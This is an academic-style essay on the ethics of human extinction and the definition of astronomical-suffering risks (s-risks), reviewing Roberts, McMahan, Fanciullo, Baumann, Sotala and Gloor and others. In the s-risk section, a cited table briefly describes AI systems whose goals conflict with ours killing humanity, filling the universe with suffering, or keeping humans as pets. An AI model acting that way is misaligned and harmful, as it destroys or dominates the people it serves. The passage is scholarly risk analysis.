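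Her argument still implies that secretly sterilising everyone would be wrong, because many people want children, and that killing everyone painlessly would be wrong too. But it concerns wrongness, so someone could accept it and still think that a world without people would be a worse outcome. As Beard and Kaczmarek argued, contractualists could also let possible people have claims, in which case the argument fails even as an account of wrongness.

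The equivalence view can imply that a disaster with survivors is worse than extinction. Suppose two viruses have the same small chance of escaping from a laboratory. The first would kill six billion people at once and then five million a year for a thousand years, for a total of eleven billion early deaths. The second would kill all eight billion people now alive. If only suffering and early deaths count, and the suffering per victim is the same, a government that can afford only one vaccine should protect us from the first virus, a conclusion most people will find perverse.

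A defender could answer that the survivable virus's later victims would never have existed if the other virus had struck, so their early deaths don't leave them worse off than extinction would have. This helps if we compare the two outbreaks. But compared with no outbreak, the survivable virus still cuts short three billion more lives.

### McMahan and the infertility pill

An even more direct challenge comes from a case by the philosopher Jonathan Glover. A pill would make everyone now alive as happy as possible, but it would also make them infertile, so they would be the last generation. Roberts illustrates it with these levels of welfare:

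| Choice | People alive now | Future people |
|---|---|---|
| Many refuse the pill | 8 each | 10 each |
| Everyone takes the pill | 10 each | Never exist |

On the equivalence view, everyone should be glad to take it, because no one dies early and every existing person gains. People who think it would be terrible must find a reason unrelated to how humanity goes extinct.

McMahan is one of them, and thinks extinction would be the worst of all practically possible outcomes. He tried to explain why in a 2024 paper, *Human Extinction and the Morality of Procreation*. He argues that if taking the pill makes things worse even though it is better for everyone alive, the explanation must refer to the people who could have had good lives. In his view, these people matter for their own sakes, not just because their happiness would increase a total, and they matter whether or not they ever exist. A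 good life would also benefit them, although McMahan, like Parfit, denies that existing would be better for them than never existing.

Roberts agrees with McMahan except on the last point, since she thinks existing would be better for possible people. But she argues that this doesn't show that extinction is bad, because McMahan also needs to establish that missing out on existence counts against the outcome in which a person never exists. She defends a rival principle, the loss distinction thesis, which holds that a person's loss counts against an outcome only if that person exists in it at some time. On this view, when a car hits a child, the loss makes the world where the accident happens worse because the child exists in that world. A child who is never conceived doesn't exist in the world where it misses out, so its loss doesn't count against that world. We can therefore say that possible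 people matter without saying that all their losses do.

McMahan objects that if a child's misery is a reason not to create it, a child's happiness should be a reason to create it, since both children matter and have a great deal at stake. Roberts replies that the miserable child exists in the world where it suffers, while the happy child does not exist in the world where it misses out. This is exactly the difference she describes in her principle.

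Roberts's principle is not arbitrary, but it is very close to the procreation asymmetry, and someone who rejects the asymmetry will probably reject the principle too. Roberts agrees that the two are either both right or both wrong. She claims that McMahan can't just assume the principle is false, and she seems to be right about that.

#### Settling a distant planet

In McMahan's other argument, we could fill a distant planet with people. It is statistically certain that many would have good lives and a much smaller number would have bad ones. He argues that if misery counts against creating people and happiness never counts in favour, we must leave the planet empty, but he thinks we should settle it.

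Roberts agrees that we may settle it, but for a different reason. She compares the choice to a parent's decision about a child whose lifetime welfare will otherwise be zero. The parent can be permitted to take a risk that will probably give the child a very good life but might give it a miserable one, even if the risk turns out badly. Each possible settler would also have a very good chance of a good life, so we may take the risk for each of them, without using one person's happiness to make up for another's misery.

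The comparison is imperfect because the parent's child exists either way and has something to lose if the parent does nothing. Her own principle implies that a settler who never exists loses nothing that counts. Still, someone who thinks, as Pummer does, that happiness can make creating people permissible but never required could accept her conclusion.

However, Roberts holds that the settled planet, with some miserable people on it, is a worse outcome than the empty one, even though choosing it is permissible. Any realistic human future will also contain some miserable people. By the same reasoning, if we set aside effects on people who exist anyway, humanity's survival would be permissible but worse than its painless extinction. Roberts describes her position as neutrality about extra happy people, but in realistic cases it ranks these outcomes as a pro-extinctionist would.

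### How strong a reason survival gives

McMahan ended his paper with a dilemma for his own view. If we have only a weak reason to create a happy person, then our reason to prevent extinction is weaker than many people believe. A strong reason would explain why preventing extinction is important, but it would also give us a duty to have children far more often than most people will accept.

A supporter of the further-loss view could say that the reason to create each additional person is weak, but that many such reasons add up. On this view, a couple might have only a slight reason to have one more child, easily outweighed by their other plans, but 500 trillion slight reasons would together be overwhelming.

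Roberts objects to giving missing lives a reduced weight, and asks how many of them would balance a loss to someone who exists. In her example, you are holding a bobcat kitten and you let it suffer. She doesn't think you could make up for this by bringing one happy kitten into existence, or even forty. Most people will probably agree. But you couldn't make up for it by rescuing twenty other kittens either, and that doesn't mean rescuing kittens has no value. The example may show only that doing good elsewhere doesn't excuse cruelty.

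Her other worry, which is harder to answer, is that if extinction is the worst possible outcome, it could be right to make life much worse for everyone, now and in the future, for a tiny chance that humanity survives forever. Parfit's three premises don't rule this out. A supporter of the further-loss view can limit what we may demand of people, or refuse to let tiny probabilities of enormous benefits decide what we do, but either restriction needs a separate argument.

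### Why pro-extinctionists reject killing

Pro-extinctionists prefer a world without people for various reasons. Some think that life is bad by its nature. The philosopher Arthur Schopenhauer, who never explicitly called for extinction, thought it would have been better if the Earth had stayed as lifeless as the moon. Others point to actual misery, such as the about 735 million people who are malnourished and the estimated 50 million who live in slavery. Some environmentalists want humanity to disappear for the sake of other species.

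Torres counts Knutsson as a pro-extinctionist because Knutsson has called an empty world the best possible world, though he would not call it good. Someone can think an empty world is better than ours because it contains nothing bad, without thinking it contains anything good.

Benatar distinguishes killing-extinction, in which someone or something kills people, from dying-extinction, in which people stop having children and the last generation dies naturally. He accepts only dying-extinction. He holds that coming into existence is always a harm, but he need not think that people would be better off dead, because a life that was not worth starting can still be worth continuing. Killing someone with such a life takes away something they have an interest in keeping.

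He also worries that the last generation's lives might be very miserable, which could justify creating some new people so that the population shrinks gradually. This is a large concession from someone who thinks that creating people always harms them, because the new people would suffer partly for the benefit of those already alive.

Nearly all pro-extinctionists oppose killing. The motto of the Voluntary Human Extinction Movement is "May we live long and die out". One of the few exceptions is the Gaia Liberation Front, an environmentalist group that has advocated killing everyone.

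Roberts objects to antinatalism, which for her includes the view that extinction would be better even if everyone in the future would be happy. She imagines that she had a third child who was as happy as possible and whose existence made nobody else worse off. An antinatalist would have to say that the child made the world worse, which she finds highly implausible. Benatar has to accept this conclusion if the child would feel any pain at all. Pro-extinctionists who rely on the amount of misery in the world can avoid it by saying that real parents and civilisations have no guarantee of such an outcome. But they then have to show that the misery outweighs everything good in people's lives, which they can't do with figures on hunger and slavery unless they also account for the good.

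The procreation asymmetry might also seem to favour extinction, since it counts future misery and ignores future happiness. Mogensen's *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival* draws on another of his papers, in which he denies that the asymmetry supports anti-natalism.

Pro-extinctionists also have to explain why they reject killing. If 500 trillion future lives would be bad enough to make extinction better, the harm of eight billion deaths looks small. Someone who judges acts only by how much suffering they prevent would have trouble ruling out painlessly killing everyone. Benatar can rule it out by saying that it is wrong to kill people who want to live, whatever the benefits. That is a good reason not to kill anyone, but it doesn't change which outcome is better. If an asteroid killed everyone, nobody would have done wrong, and he might still have to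 say that this was better than if the asteroid had missed.

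## Whether extinction destroys anything besides welfare

Mogensen points out that even if humanity survives, billions of people will die, many of them horribly and before their time. The main difference from extinction is that others will outlive them. People who are neutral about creating happy lives need to explain why this matters without appealing to the survivors' happy descendants.

In 1978, the philosopher Jonathan Bennett denied that the happiness of possible people gives us a reason to create them. He still wanted humanity to continue, but admitted that this was a personal preference rather than a principle. Other philosophers have since looked for a principle. Fanciullo (2024), in *Why prevent human extinction?*, calls their proposals "additional value views" because, according to each, humanity's survival has some value beyond the welfare of future people.

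You can test whether you hold a view like this by comparing two futures. In the first, half of all future lives are slightly good and half are slightly bad, and their total welfare is exactly zero. In the second, humanity dies out peacefully, with no early deaths. If you think good and bad lives cancel out but still prefer the first future, you value something besides future welfare.

### Humanity's value for its own sake

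In *On the survival of humanity* (2017), Frick compares two reasons for keeping humanity going. One is that we should maximize the number of happy lives. The other, which he favours, is that humanity has final value, meaning it is valuable for its own sake rather than for anything it produces. He thinks great works of art, wonders of nature and cultures have final value too, and that valuing such things properly involves being disposed to make sure they survive. If someone claimed to love the Welsh language for its own sake but didn't care whether anybody would speak it in fifty years, we would doubt that they loved it.

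This fits well with Frick's view that we have no reason to create people just because they would be happy. We could want humanity to survive without wanting the population to be as large as possible, just as someone can want a cathedral to survive without wanting a second one.

One difficulty is saying what has to survive. In *‘Humanity’* (2024), Finneron-Burns observes that philosophers use the word in many ways. If humanity is a biological species, our descendants would destroy something valuable by gradually evolving into another species, even if they kept our languages and music. If humanity is instead a way of life, another species could carry it on, so the extinction of *Homo sapiens* might destroy nothing of final value.

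### Projects that need later generations

Samuel Scheffler's best-known argument is about people alive now. In his book *Death and the Afterlife*, "afterlife" means the lives other people will lead after we die. *Valuing the “Afterlife”* (Hiller, 2023) says Scheffler argues that we value the future even more than the present, though we don't immediately realize it.

A doctor working on a disease that nobody will be able to cure for another century might see little point in continuing her work if she learned that humanity would die out shortly after her death. Handfield explains in *A good exit* that Scheffler extends this to many ordinary activities, whose value for us depends on later people valuing similar things. James Lenman had earlier compared our dismay at extinction to that of people who plan to have children and then learn they can't.

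An advantage of this explanation is that the loss has victims. The doctor exists, and extinction ruins what she has worked for, so even someone who thinks extinction is bad only because of its effects on existing people could count this as a harm.

But some generation has to be the last, so Lenman argues in *On becoming extinct* (2002) that, from an impersonal point of view, it doesn't matter exactly when humanity disappears. Handfield replies that there is always a reason to postpone extinction. If humanity ends in 2200 rather than 2300, this is worse for the people of 2200, whose projects fail. The people of 2300 would suffer the same misfortune if humanity ended then, but the later date wouldn't be worse for them, because they would never have existed if humanity had ended in 2200.

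The same reasoning favours postponement even if the people of 2300 will be miserable. Handfield recognizes that such reasons do not depend on how much future generations suffer. He expects our descendants eventually to face a tragic conflict between their own attachments, which give them reason to go on, and an impartial view of the future, which gives them reason to stop.

Besides his argument from present projects, Scheffler appealed in a 2018 book to the value of humanity itself. He wanted the chain of generations to continue under conditions in which people can flourish. This second argument is close to Frick's and has similar difficulties.

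### Unfinished work

Bennett thought it would be a shame if humanity's story stopped soon, because the story has been exciting and some of our long-term endeavours aren't complete. *Unfinished Business* (Knutzen 2023) develops this remark into a theory. Scheffler's account mostly gives us reason to preserve what we already value, so a culture that never changed again would satisfy it. Knutzen thinks progress matters too.

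Knutzen distinguishes perpetuation-value, the value of keeping something going, from progress-value, the value of getting closer to a worthwhile goal. Art has no obvious endpoint, so continuing it may be good, but it makes no sense to talk of completing it. Science aims at a systematic understanding of nature, and each generation can build on what earlier ones discovered. He compares this to a relay race that lasts for several lifetimes. If the team wins, the early runners share in the victory, even though they died long before the finish.

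Not every worthwhile goal is a reason to keep humanity going. Feeding everyone may be more urgent than launching another space probe, but if there were no people, nobody would be hungry. Ending hunger is a goal about how to treat people if they exist. Knutzen thinks that wanting to know whether intelligent life exists elsewhere, by contrast, might be a reason for there to be people in the future.

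Knutzen also denies that progress is valuable only because it makes people better off. Suppose humanity could either last a long time with little cultural development, or last a shorter time and reach its full cultural potential. Average welfare is the same either way, so the longer future contains more total welfare. He thinks the shorter future would be more meaningful, and that this is at least some reason to choose it.

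Knutzen raises a serious objection to his own proposal. If people all over the world held up lights to form a pattern that would look beautiful from space, but nobody ever saw it and the participants got nothing out of it, the effort would seem pointless. Scientific progress that benefits nobody might be equally pointless. He answers that science, unlike the lights, has a valuable goal, and that people can identify with it and find meaning in taking part. This answer is reasonable, but it relies partly on what science does for the people involved, which makes it harder to tell how much value would remain without them.

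It also follows that extinction would cause no loss of progress-value once humanity had finished its important work. Knutzen accepts this because he offers only part of the explanation for why extinction is bad.

### Debts to people who made sacrifices

In *Human Extinction and Our Obligations to the Past* (2020), Kaczmarek and Beard argue that letting humanity die out would wrong people who are already dead. Some of them made grave sacrifices for future generations and the long-term future of the species. These sacrifices will be worthwhile only if future generations exist and have lives worth living.

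On this view, extinction has victims even if people who never exist have no claims on us. But the view requires that we can now wrong people who are already dead. An Epicurean would probably reject this, while anyone who agrees with Nagel that undiscovered betrayal can harm a person may find it easier to accept.

It is also unclear how many future generations we owe to people who made sacrifices in the past. A woman who risked her life in 1944 so that her grandchildren could live in freedom may already have got what she wanted. Her sacrifice wouldn't obviously become worthless if humanity died out peacefully in 2500. Knutzen is sceptical of explanations based on debts to the past, and Fanciullo finds a critique by Finneron-Burns convincing.

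### Rational activity

Another proposal is that extinction would be bad because nobody would be left to think, plan and act for reasons. Clifton considers this in *Does the value of rational activity explain the badness of human extinction?* as an alternative to the utilitarian explanation, which he thinks has two problems. One is that the utilitarian explanation conflicts with neutrality about making happy people. The other is that losing a utopia seems terrible in a way that losing a dystopia does not, although the dystopia might contain more happiness overall. For example, a utopia of a million people, each with a welfare of +80, has a total of 80 million, while a brutal dictatorship of a hundred million people, each at +1, has a total of 100 million.

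Clifton concludes, with regret, that rational activity faces similar but "more robust" objections. We have reason to make people rational, for instance by educating them, but this doesn't give us reason to create additional rational people. Rational activity also seems a poor way to tell a utopia from a dystopia, because a prisoner planning his escape may reason as carefully as a free person planning a holiday.

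Lavazza and Vilaça (2024), in *Human Extinction and AI*, make the bolder claim that humans collectively have "absolute intrinsic value" as sentient, conscious and rational beings. If "absolute" means that no amount of misery can outweigh this value, we would have to keep humanity going however horrible people's lives became.

### Fanciullo's miserable humanity

Fanciullo uses such a future to test all additional value views. In one outcome, people continue to be born indefinitely, but every life is miserable, with no chance of improvement. In the other, humanity dies out naturally in about 2200, so we can ignore early deaths. He thinks we should clearly prefer extinction, and expects most defenders of additional values to agree. Frick, for example, wants humanity to flourish, not merely to survive, and says our reason to preserve it would "presumably be outweighed or cancelled" if our descendants'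 lives were not worth living.

Survival therefore can't have unlimited value, and Fanciullo asks how much value it has. He starts with a future in which every life is barely worth living, which he expects nearly everyone to consider better than extinction. He then makes the lives slightly bad, one at a time, until none is worth living. At some point, survival must stop being better than extinction.

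Suppose, using invented numbers, that there will be a thousand future people if humanity survives. A slightly good life counts as +1, a slightly bad one as −1, and extinction as 0. Humanity's survival has an additional value of 100.

| Future | Total welfare | With the value of survival |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 slightly good lives | +1,000 | +1,100 |
| 500 slightly good, 500 slightly bad | 0 | +100 |
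| 499 slightly good, 501 slightly bad | −2 | +98 |
| 450 slightly good, 550 slightly bad | −100 | 0 |
| 1,000 slightly bad lives | −1,000 | −900 |
| 1,000 miserable lives at −50 | −50,000 | −49,900 |

If only welfare counts, survival becomes worse than extinction once bad lives outnumber good ones. If survival has an additional value of 100, it becomes worse only after 550 lives have become bad. An additional value of 500 raises that threshold to 750 lives, and with 60,000 even the miserable future would be better than extinction. Fanciullo objects that we have no principled way to choose between these values.

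A defender of the additional value could say that survival is never better than extinction when total welfare is negative. But then the additional value makes survival better only when total welfare is exactly zero, and adding a single slightly bad life would be enough to change that. Fanciullo thinks a value that is supposed to be very important should matter far more than this.

Another possible reply is that the two outcomes are "imprecisely equal", Parfit's term for cases like the choice facing Sartre's student. A future with slightly more bad lives than good ones might then be neither better nor worse than extinction. But if a thousand bad lives are definitely worse than extinction, imprecise equality must still end at some point. That point could be the last step, where the only good life disappears, but Fanciullo finds it hard to believe that one barely good life could matter so much.

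He admits that he hasn't shown additional value views to be false, since there may be a correct weight that we can't discover. His objection is also less damaging than it first appears, because counting only welfare removes this arbitrary weight but still requires another. To call a life barely worth living, we must first decide how much pleasure makes up for how much pain, and people disagree about this too. Someone who thinks that a month of agony outweighs decades of mild contentment will put the zero point in a different place from someone who doesn't.

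### Value that depends on how people live

Fanciullo later narrowed his objection. In *Human extinction and conditional value* (2025), he distinguishes outright from conditional value views and concludes that many conditional views avoid the recent objections entirely, although they have drawbacks and face a further challenge.

Misery might outweigh the value of humanity's survival, or survival might have no value when people are miserable. The difference is like that between outweighing a promise and cancelling it. If you miss lunch with a friend to help an injured stranger, the stranger's need outweighs your promise, but the promise still counts for something. If your friend tells you not to come, the promise no longer counts at all.

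On a simple conditional view, survival could be worth 100 if total welfare isn't negative, and nothing otherwise. The future with 500 good and 500 bad lives is then worth +100, while the one with 499 good lives is worth −2. So a value can be large even if it can't outweigh any misery, but it is odd that making one life slightly worse reduces the value of the future by 102.

A more gradual condition avoids the sudden drop. Suppose survival in itself is worth 100 multiplied by the share of lives that are good. This value is zero if everyone is miserable, and survival is better than extinction with 477 good lives but not with 476. We still have to justify the figure of 100, so this condition only partly solves the problem of choosing a weight.

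### How these values affect the comparison

Most of these values make extinction worse, but not astronomically worse, because they don't grow with the number of future people. A few million people could keep humanity going as well as 10²³ could. Scientists need to complete physics only once, and the number of people whose sacrifices we might betray is finite. Rational activity could be an exception if more of it is always better, because its value would then grow without limit as the future gets longer.

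Suppose humanity's survival is in itself worth as much as saving ten billion lives. Adding the eight billion deaths it would cause, extinction would be as bad as eighteen billion deaths. Reducing its probability by one in a million would then be worth 18,000 lives on average, and a health programme certain to save 20,000 would do more good. If we instead count Sagan's 500 trillion future people in full, the same reduction would be worth 500 million lives. Someone who cares about humanity for its own sake can therefore have a strong reason to prevent extinction without thinking that doing so takes priority over almost everything else.

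The comparison with astronomical suffering depends on whether these values survive in a future where everyone is miserable.

| What might have value | In a miserable future |
|---|---|
| Humanity's survival alone | Preserved |
| Humanity's survival in a flourishing state | Lost |
| Present projects | Preserved if later people continue them |
| Scientific progress | Possible |
| Sacrifices for posterity | Not worthwhile, since lives must be worth living |
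| Rational activity | Preserved if people can still think and plan |

If survival alone has value, a miserable future preserves something that extinction destroys. This makes extinction look worse compared with astronomical suffering, though whether it is permissible to preserve that value when doing so means other people live in agony is a separate question. If survival has value only when people flourish, both outcomes destroy that value, and the miserable future adds an enormous amount of suffering.

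## What counts as astronomical suffering

A future in which nearly everyone is happy but trillions are in agony is harder to classify than one in which everyone is miserable. Writers on s-risks have used two definitions, which can give different answers.

### Suffering so far and suffering to come

In their 2016 essay on s-risks for the Center on Long-Term Risk, David Althaus and Lukas Gloor originally defined s-risks as events that would cause suffering "vastly exceeding all suffering that has existed on Earth so far". They credit Brian Tomasik with essentially coining the term in 2013. Sotala and Gloor's *Superintelligence as a Cause or Cure for Risks of Astronomical Suffering* (2017) kept the comparison with past suffering and specified that the suffering must be severe, as Daniel did the same year. Tobias Baumann's book *Avoiding the Worst* (2022), which Knutsson quotes, uses almost the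 same wording.

In the current version of the essay, last edited in 2019, an s-risk must instead involve suffering that is significant relative to expected future suffering. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Beginner's guide to reducing s-risks* (DiGiovanni, 2023) adopts this definition. Expected future suffering is the average amount of suffering across all possible futures, weighted by their probabilities, excluding any that intelligent life from Earth could never influence.

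Suppose there is a 10% chance that the future will contain 10²⁰ terrible lives and a 90% chance that it will contain none. The expected number is 10¹⁹. An event that added a trillion terrible lives, about ten times the number of people who have ever lived, would add only a ten-millionth of the expected number. It might count as an s-risk under the older definition, but it would not under the newer one.

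The older definition is less objective than it looks, because although the past is fixed, nobody knows how much suffering there has been on Earth. The answer depends mostly on animals. Baumann points out that wild animals are the vast majority of sentient beings, and Sotala and Gloor cite a committee of the US National Research Council that thought at least all vertebrates should be considered capable of pain. If only humans count, the total covers the roughly a hundred billion people who have lived so far. If a trillion animals have suffered severely in each of the past 500 million years (an invented figure), the total is 5 × 10²⁰, or five billion times as many.

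"Vastly" is also vague. Baumann (2018), in *A typology of s-risks*, requires s-risks to be several orders of magnitude larger, but there he compares them with current suffering rather than all past suffering. He therefore doesn't count factory farming as an s-risk, although DiGiovanni's guide reports that people now kill about 70 billion land animals a year for meat.

### Three test cases

| Case | Compared with Earth's past | Compared with expected suffering |
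|---|---|---|
| Vast happy civilisation, one life in a thousand terrible | An s-risk if the civilisation is large enough | An s-risk unless we expect far more suffering anyway |
| Small population in torture for ages | Probably not an s-risk | An s-risk only if we expect little other suffering |
| Wild-animal suffering on many planets | An s-risk | An s-risk if we can influence it and don't expect far more |

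Bostrom's more cautious figure of 10²³ people in the Virgo Supercluster illustrates the first case. If one life in a thousand is terrible, each generation contains 10²⁰ terrible lives, a billion times the number of human lives so far. If animals count and the invented figure above is right, it would take five generations to match Earth's past and many more to vastly exceed it.

Althaus and Gloor describe a future with 10³⁵ happy beings and 10²⁵ unhappy ones. Only one being in ten billion is unhappy, but they still call this an s-risk. Knutsson says that writers on s-risks generally count such mixed outcomes as s-risks.

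Sotala and Gloor distinguish mixed futures from worse ones. In what they call an astronomical suffering outcome, a fraction of the population suffers so much that the total far exceeds all the suffering in Earth's history. In a net suffering outcome, people with mostly unhappy lives outnumber people with mostly happy ones at some point in time. In a pan-generational net suffering outcome, the unhappy outnumber the happy among everyone who will ever live. The civilisation with one terrible life in a thousand belongs only to the first category. People can agree that its suffering is astronomical while disagreeing about whether its happiness outweighs that suffering.

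In the second case, torturers keep a thousand people alive and in agony for a million years, which adds up to a billion years of torture. But if each of the hundred billion people who have ever lived had about four days of comparable agony, they have suffered just as much in total. The torture therefore doesn't vastly exceed all suffering so far, although it is hard to imagine anything worse happening to a person. Knutsson similarly says that even very long and horrible lives add up to relatively little misery if nobody can create more of them.

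If those thousand people were the only ones left, this would be a net suffering outcome. So would a world of a thousand people whose lives were slightly more unhappy than happy, because Sotala and Gloor's category depends on how many people suffer and not on how badly they suffer. Their categories help describe who is unhappy, but they don't measure how bad an outcome is.

In the third case, settlers spread wildlife to other planets and do nothing to protect the animals from hunger, predators and disease. According to DiGiovanni's guide, each planet would then, on average, repeat the suffering of Earth's evolutionary history. With ten thousand such planets, the total would be ten thousand times Earth's. We don't need to know which animals can suffer to make this comparison, because the same kinds of animals appear on both sides. The older definition is also easiest to apply to this case.

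Under the newer definition, suffering counts only if we can influence it. If animals are already suffering on planets that nobody from Earth can ever reach, their suffering doesn't count. Baumann would still call it an s-risk, though a "non-influenceable" one that is not worth any effort.

### Mild discomfort in a happy universe

Rozas raises another case in *Review of the book: Tobias Baumann, Avoiding the Worst* (Rozas, 2023). Suppose people spread throughout the universe and all have amazing lives, except that each has a very mild unpleasant sensation for a few minutes. If there are enough people, the total suffering is astronomical. Rozas objects that Baumann would have to call this a very serious s-risk.

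The definition that Knutsson quotes seems to avoid this objection because it requires "severe" suffering, which excludes mild sensations. But then somebody has to decide where severe suffering begins. If chronic back pain falls just below the line, a universe full of people with it is not an s-risk.

Rozas considers two other solutions and admits that they also have unpalatable implications. One is to look at average well-being, but then a thousand people in torture would be worse than a billion people in slightly milder torture. The other is to count the lives in which the bad outweighs the good. This would ignore a year of torture in a long and otherwise happy life.

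Rozas also thinks the threshold is too high, because it excludes factory farming, and prefers to define s-risks as possible futures that may contain "substantial amounts of suffering". This definition would presumably also include many ordinary wars and epidemics, so we would need another word for suffering on the scale of galaxies.

### Whether s-risks are existential risks

Daniel introduced s-risks as a subclass of existential risks. Extinction would remove everything valuable from the future of humanity and its successors. He thought an s-risk could be worse because it could affect all sentient life in the universe and would add things that are bad in themselves. Bostrom had allowed for a "hellish" severity in 2013 but gave no examples. Sotala and Gloor give one, a "global hellscape", and put it next to extinction in the row for global risks in Bostrom's grid. Bostrom had put both outcomes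 in the same cell.

ignoranceprior, Bensinger and eFish, in *Risks of Astronomical Suffering (S-risks)*, also classify s-risks as existential risks, on the grounds that they would drastically curtail the potential of intelligent life. They then divide existential risks according to whether humans die out and whether there is immense suffering. Their examples all involve an artificial intelligence whose goals conflict with ours.

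| | Humans go extinct | Humans don't go extinct |
|---|---|---|
| **Immense suffering** | The AI kills everyone and simulates many suffering alien civilisations | The AI fills the universe with severe suffering |
| **No immense suffering** | The AI kills everyone | The AI keeps humans as pets and limits their growth |

Other causes could produce the same four combinations. For example, human extinction and astronomical suffering could happen together if humans seeded a thousand planets with wildlife and then died out, leaving the animals to suffer for another billion years.

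All four combinations in this table are existential risks, so the table can't be used to determine whether some s-risks are not existential risks. Baumann (2017), in *S-risk FAQ*, uses a different table, which sorts risks by whether they are s-risks and whether they are existential risks. An empty universe is an existential risk but not an s-risk. His example of an s-risk that is not an existential risk is a civilisation that uses "suffering subroutines", parts of computer programs that can suffer, but otherwise reaches its potential.

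The happy civilisation with one terrible life in a thousand could go in the same category. If each happy life has a welfare of +10 and each terrible life has −100, the total for every thousand people is 999 × 10 − 100 = 9,890, compared with 10,000 if everyone were happy. On the total view, this future has 98.9% of the value it could have had with the same population, so the loss is far too small to be an existential catastrophe.

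Baumann describes a second view, on which "potential" depends on a person's values. Someone might value a future in space only if nobody in it suffers severely. For this person, a civilisation in space that contains severe suffering has failed to reach its potential, so every s-risk is an existential risk. Daniel qualified his claim for the same reason.

It seems best to treat s-risks and existential risks as overlapping classes. Calling s-risks a subclass of existential risks implies that the happy civilisation has lost most of its potential, which a supporter of the total view would deny. Althaus and Gloor have another reason to keep the two apart. They object that Bostrom's definition lumps vast suffering together with extinction, and that people often use "existential risk" to mean only extinction.

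*Risks of Astronomical Suffering* also mentions "hyperexistential risk", the risk of fates worse than death on an astronomical scale, and suggests that all s-risks are arguably hyperexistential. This is plausible for a universe full of torture, but less so for a mixed future in which only a minority have terrible lives, unless the term refers only to that minority.

### How much the label says about importance

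A more serious objection to the older definition is that it covers outcomes of enormously different sizes. If all the severe suffering in Earth's history is one unit, a future with a thousand units passes the threshold, and so does a future with 10¹⁵ units, a trillion times as much.

Even someone who cared only about suffering would have little reason to work on the smaller outcome if the larger one were a real possibility. Making sure the smaller outcome never happened would prevent only a thousand units of suffering, while lowering the probability of the larger one by one in a billion would prevent a million on average.

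Existential risks don't vary in this way, because Bostrom defined them by the share of humanity's potential that would be lost. Even by his cautious estimate, delaying the settlement of the supercluster by one second would prevent far more lives than humans have lived so far. Nobody would call that an existential catastrophe, because those lives are a tiny share of what the supercluster could hold. The older definition of s-risks doesn't consider shares, so it can count an outcome as an s-risk even if it contains only a tiny share of the suffering that the future might hold.

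The newer definition is better in this respect. If there is a 1% chance of the larger outcome, the expected suffering is at least 10¹³ units. The smaller outcome is a ten-billionth of that, so it no longer counts as an s-risk.

But the newer definition also has an odd consequence. If physicists proved that the larger outcome was impossible, the smaller one might become an s-risk without itself changing. This resembles the case of the permanent dictatorship that stops being an existential catastrophe once everybody expects it. A future with a thousand times as much severe suffering as Earth has ever seen would be horrifying whether or not something worse was possible.

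Under either definition, we therefore need more than the label "s-risk" to compare an outcome with extinction or with another s-risk. We need at least a rough idea of how much suffering it involves and how likely it is.

### How vast suffering differs from many personal disasters

Vast suffering happens to individuals, but it may be more than a very large number of personal disasters, because the limits that personal disasters have had so far might not apply in the future.

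One limit on the suffering a disaster can cause is the number of people alive. A war or a famine today can't harm more than about eight billion people at once. Sotala and Gloor cite an estimate that a single star could support 10²⁵ minds. If only one in a trillion of those minds were suffering terribly, there would be 10¹³ victims, more than a thousand times the present human population. For this reason, Knutsson considers the ability to create huge numbers of new individuals a basic risk factor.

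Such numbers usually assume artificial minds, and philosophers disagree about whether these could suffer. Baumann thinks artificial minds could make s-risks particularly serious, but points out that s-risks don't depend on them. Spreading wild animals to other planets, for example, wouldn't require artificial minds.

Suffering might also become more intense. Sotala and Gloor suggest that future technology could create states of mind worse than human biology and psychology now allow, though nobody knows whether such states are possible. If they are, we could underestimate how bad an outcome was even if we counted every victim and imagined each in the worst pain anyone feels today.

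Finally, victims might be unable to escape by dying. Sotala and Gloor cite a study in which most hospital patients with severe illnesses considered being incontinent, depending on a feeding tube or being unable to get out of bed worse than death. The patients were judging imagined conditions, and people may adapt better than they expect. Still, some people choose euthanasia where the law allows it.

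Sotala and Gloor imagine a society that keeps criminals alive indefinitely to torture them, or one whose members repeatedly injure and heal slaves. On the deprivation account, death doesn't harm a person whose remaining life would contain nothing but agony, so the disaster for these victims would be that they couldn't die.

### Causes and the charge of speculation

Baumann divides s-risks by their causes. An incidental s-risk is a side effect of pursuing another goal, as when farmers keep animals in terrible conditions because it makes meat cheap. On a larger scale, a civilisation might force artificial minds to work, or simulate suffering beings for research or entertainment. In an agential s-risk, somebody intends to cause harm, perhaps out of sadism, hatred or vengefulness, or to carry out a threat in a war. A natural s-risk happens without anyone's involvement, for example if animals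 have evolved and suffer on many planets. If settlers brought the animals there, the same suffering would be incidental. Baumann worries least about natural s-risks, because we have no evidence of life elsewhere. DiGiovanni's guide adds that efforts to reduce one type can increase another. For example, humans would have to settle space to help animals on distant planets, and could then cause suffering there themselves.

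S-risks can seem too speculative to take seriously, because none has come about, as far as anyone knows, and hardly anybody wants a universe full of misery. Bostrom argued in 2003 that a civilisation able to settle space would probably also be able to give its inhabitants lives worth living.

Sotala and Gloor reply that people don't always use their abilities. At the time of writing, about 795 million people were going hungry even though a third of all food went to waste. Daniel adds that vast suffering wouldn't require anyone to be evil. Factory farmers don't want animals to suffer, and most wars don't start because somebody values suffering for its own sake.

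In his introduction to s-risks, Baumann (2017) also argues that they could happen in many unrelated ways, so at least one may be fairly likely even if each is improbable. For example, if there are twenty independent ways and each has a probability of 0.5%, the probability that at least one happens is 1 − 0.995²⁰, or about 9.5%. But many of the scenarios depend on the same assumptions, such as people or machines settling space. If all twenty required this and it had a 2% chance of happening, the probability of at least one couldn't be above 2%.

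Another reply is that the scale of the suffering makes up for its improbability. According to Rozas, Baumann puts the probability of an s-risk occurring at no less than one in a thousand. If the outcome would contain a million times as much suffering as there is now, a one-in-a-thousand chance of it is as bad, on average, as a thousand times the present amount.

Rozas objects that this reasoning leads to fanaticism, because even the tiniest probability would take priority if the suffering were great enough. Daniel denies that concern about s-risks is like Pascal's wager, in which the horror of hell is supposed to outweigh any doubt that it exists. He says Pascal relied on an arbitrarily chosen set of ancient books, whereas concern about s-risks relies on scientific theories and knowledge of how people behave. This is a good answer if the probability is about one in a thousand, but if it is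 one in a trillion, Rozas's objection still applies even when the estimate is based on better evidence.

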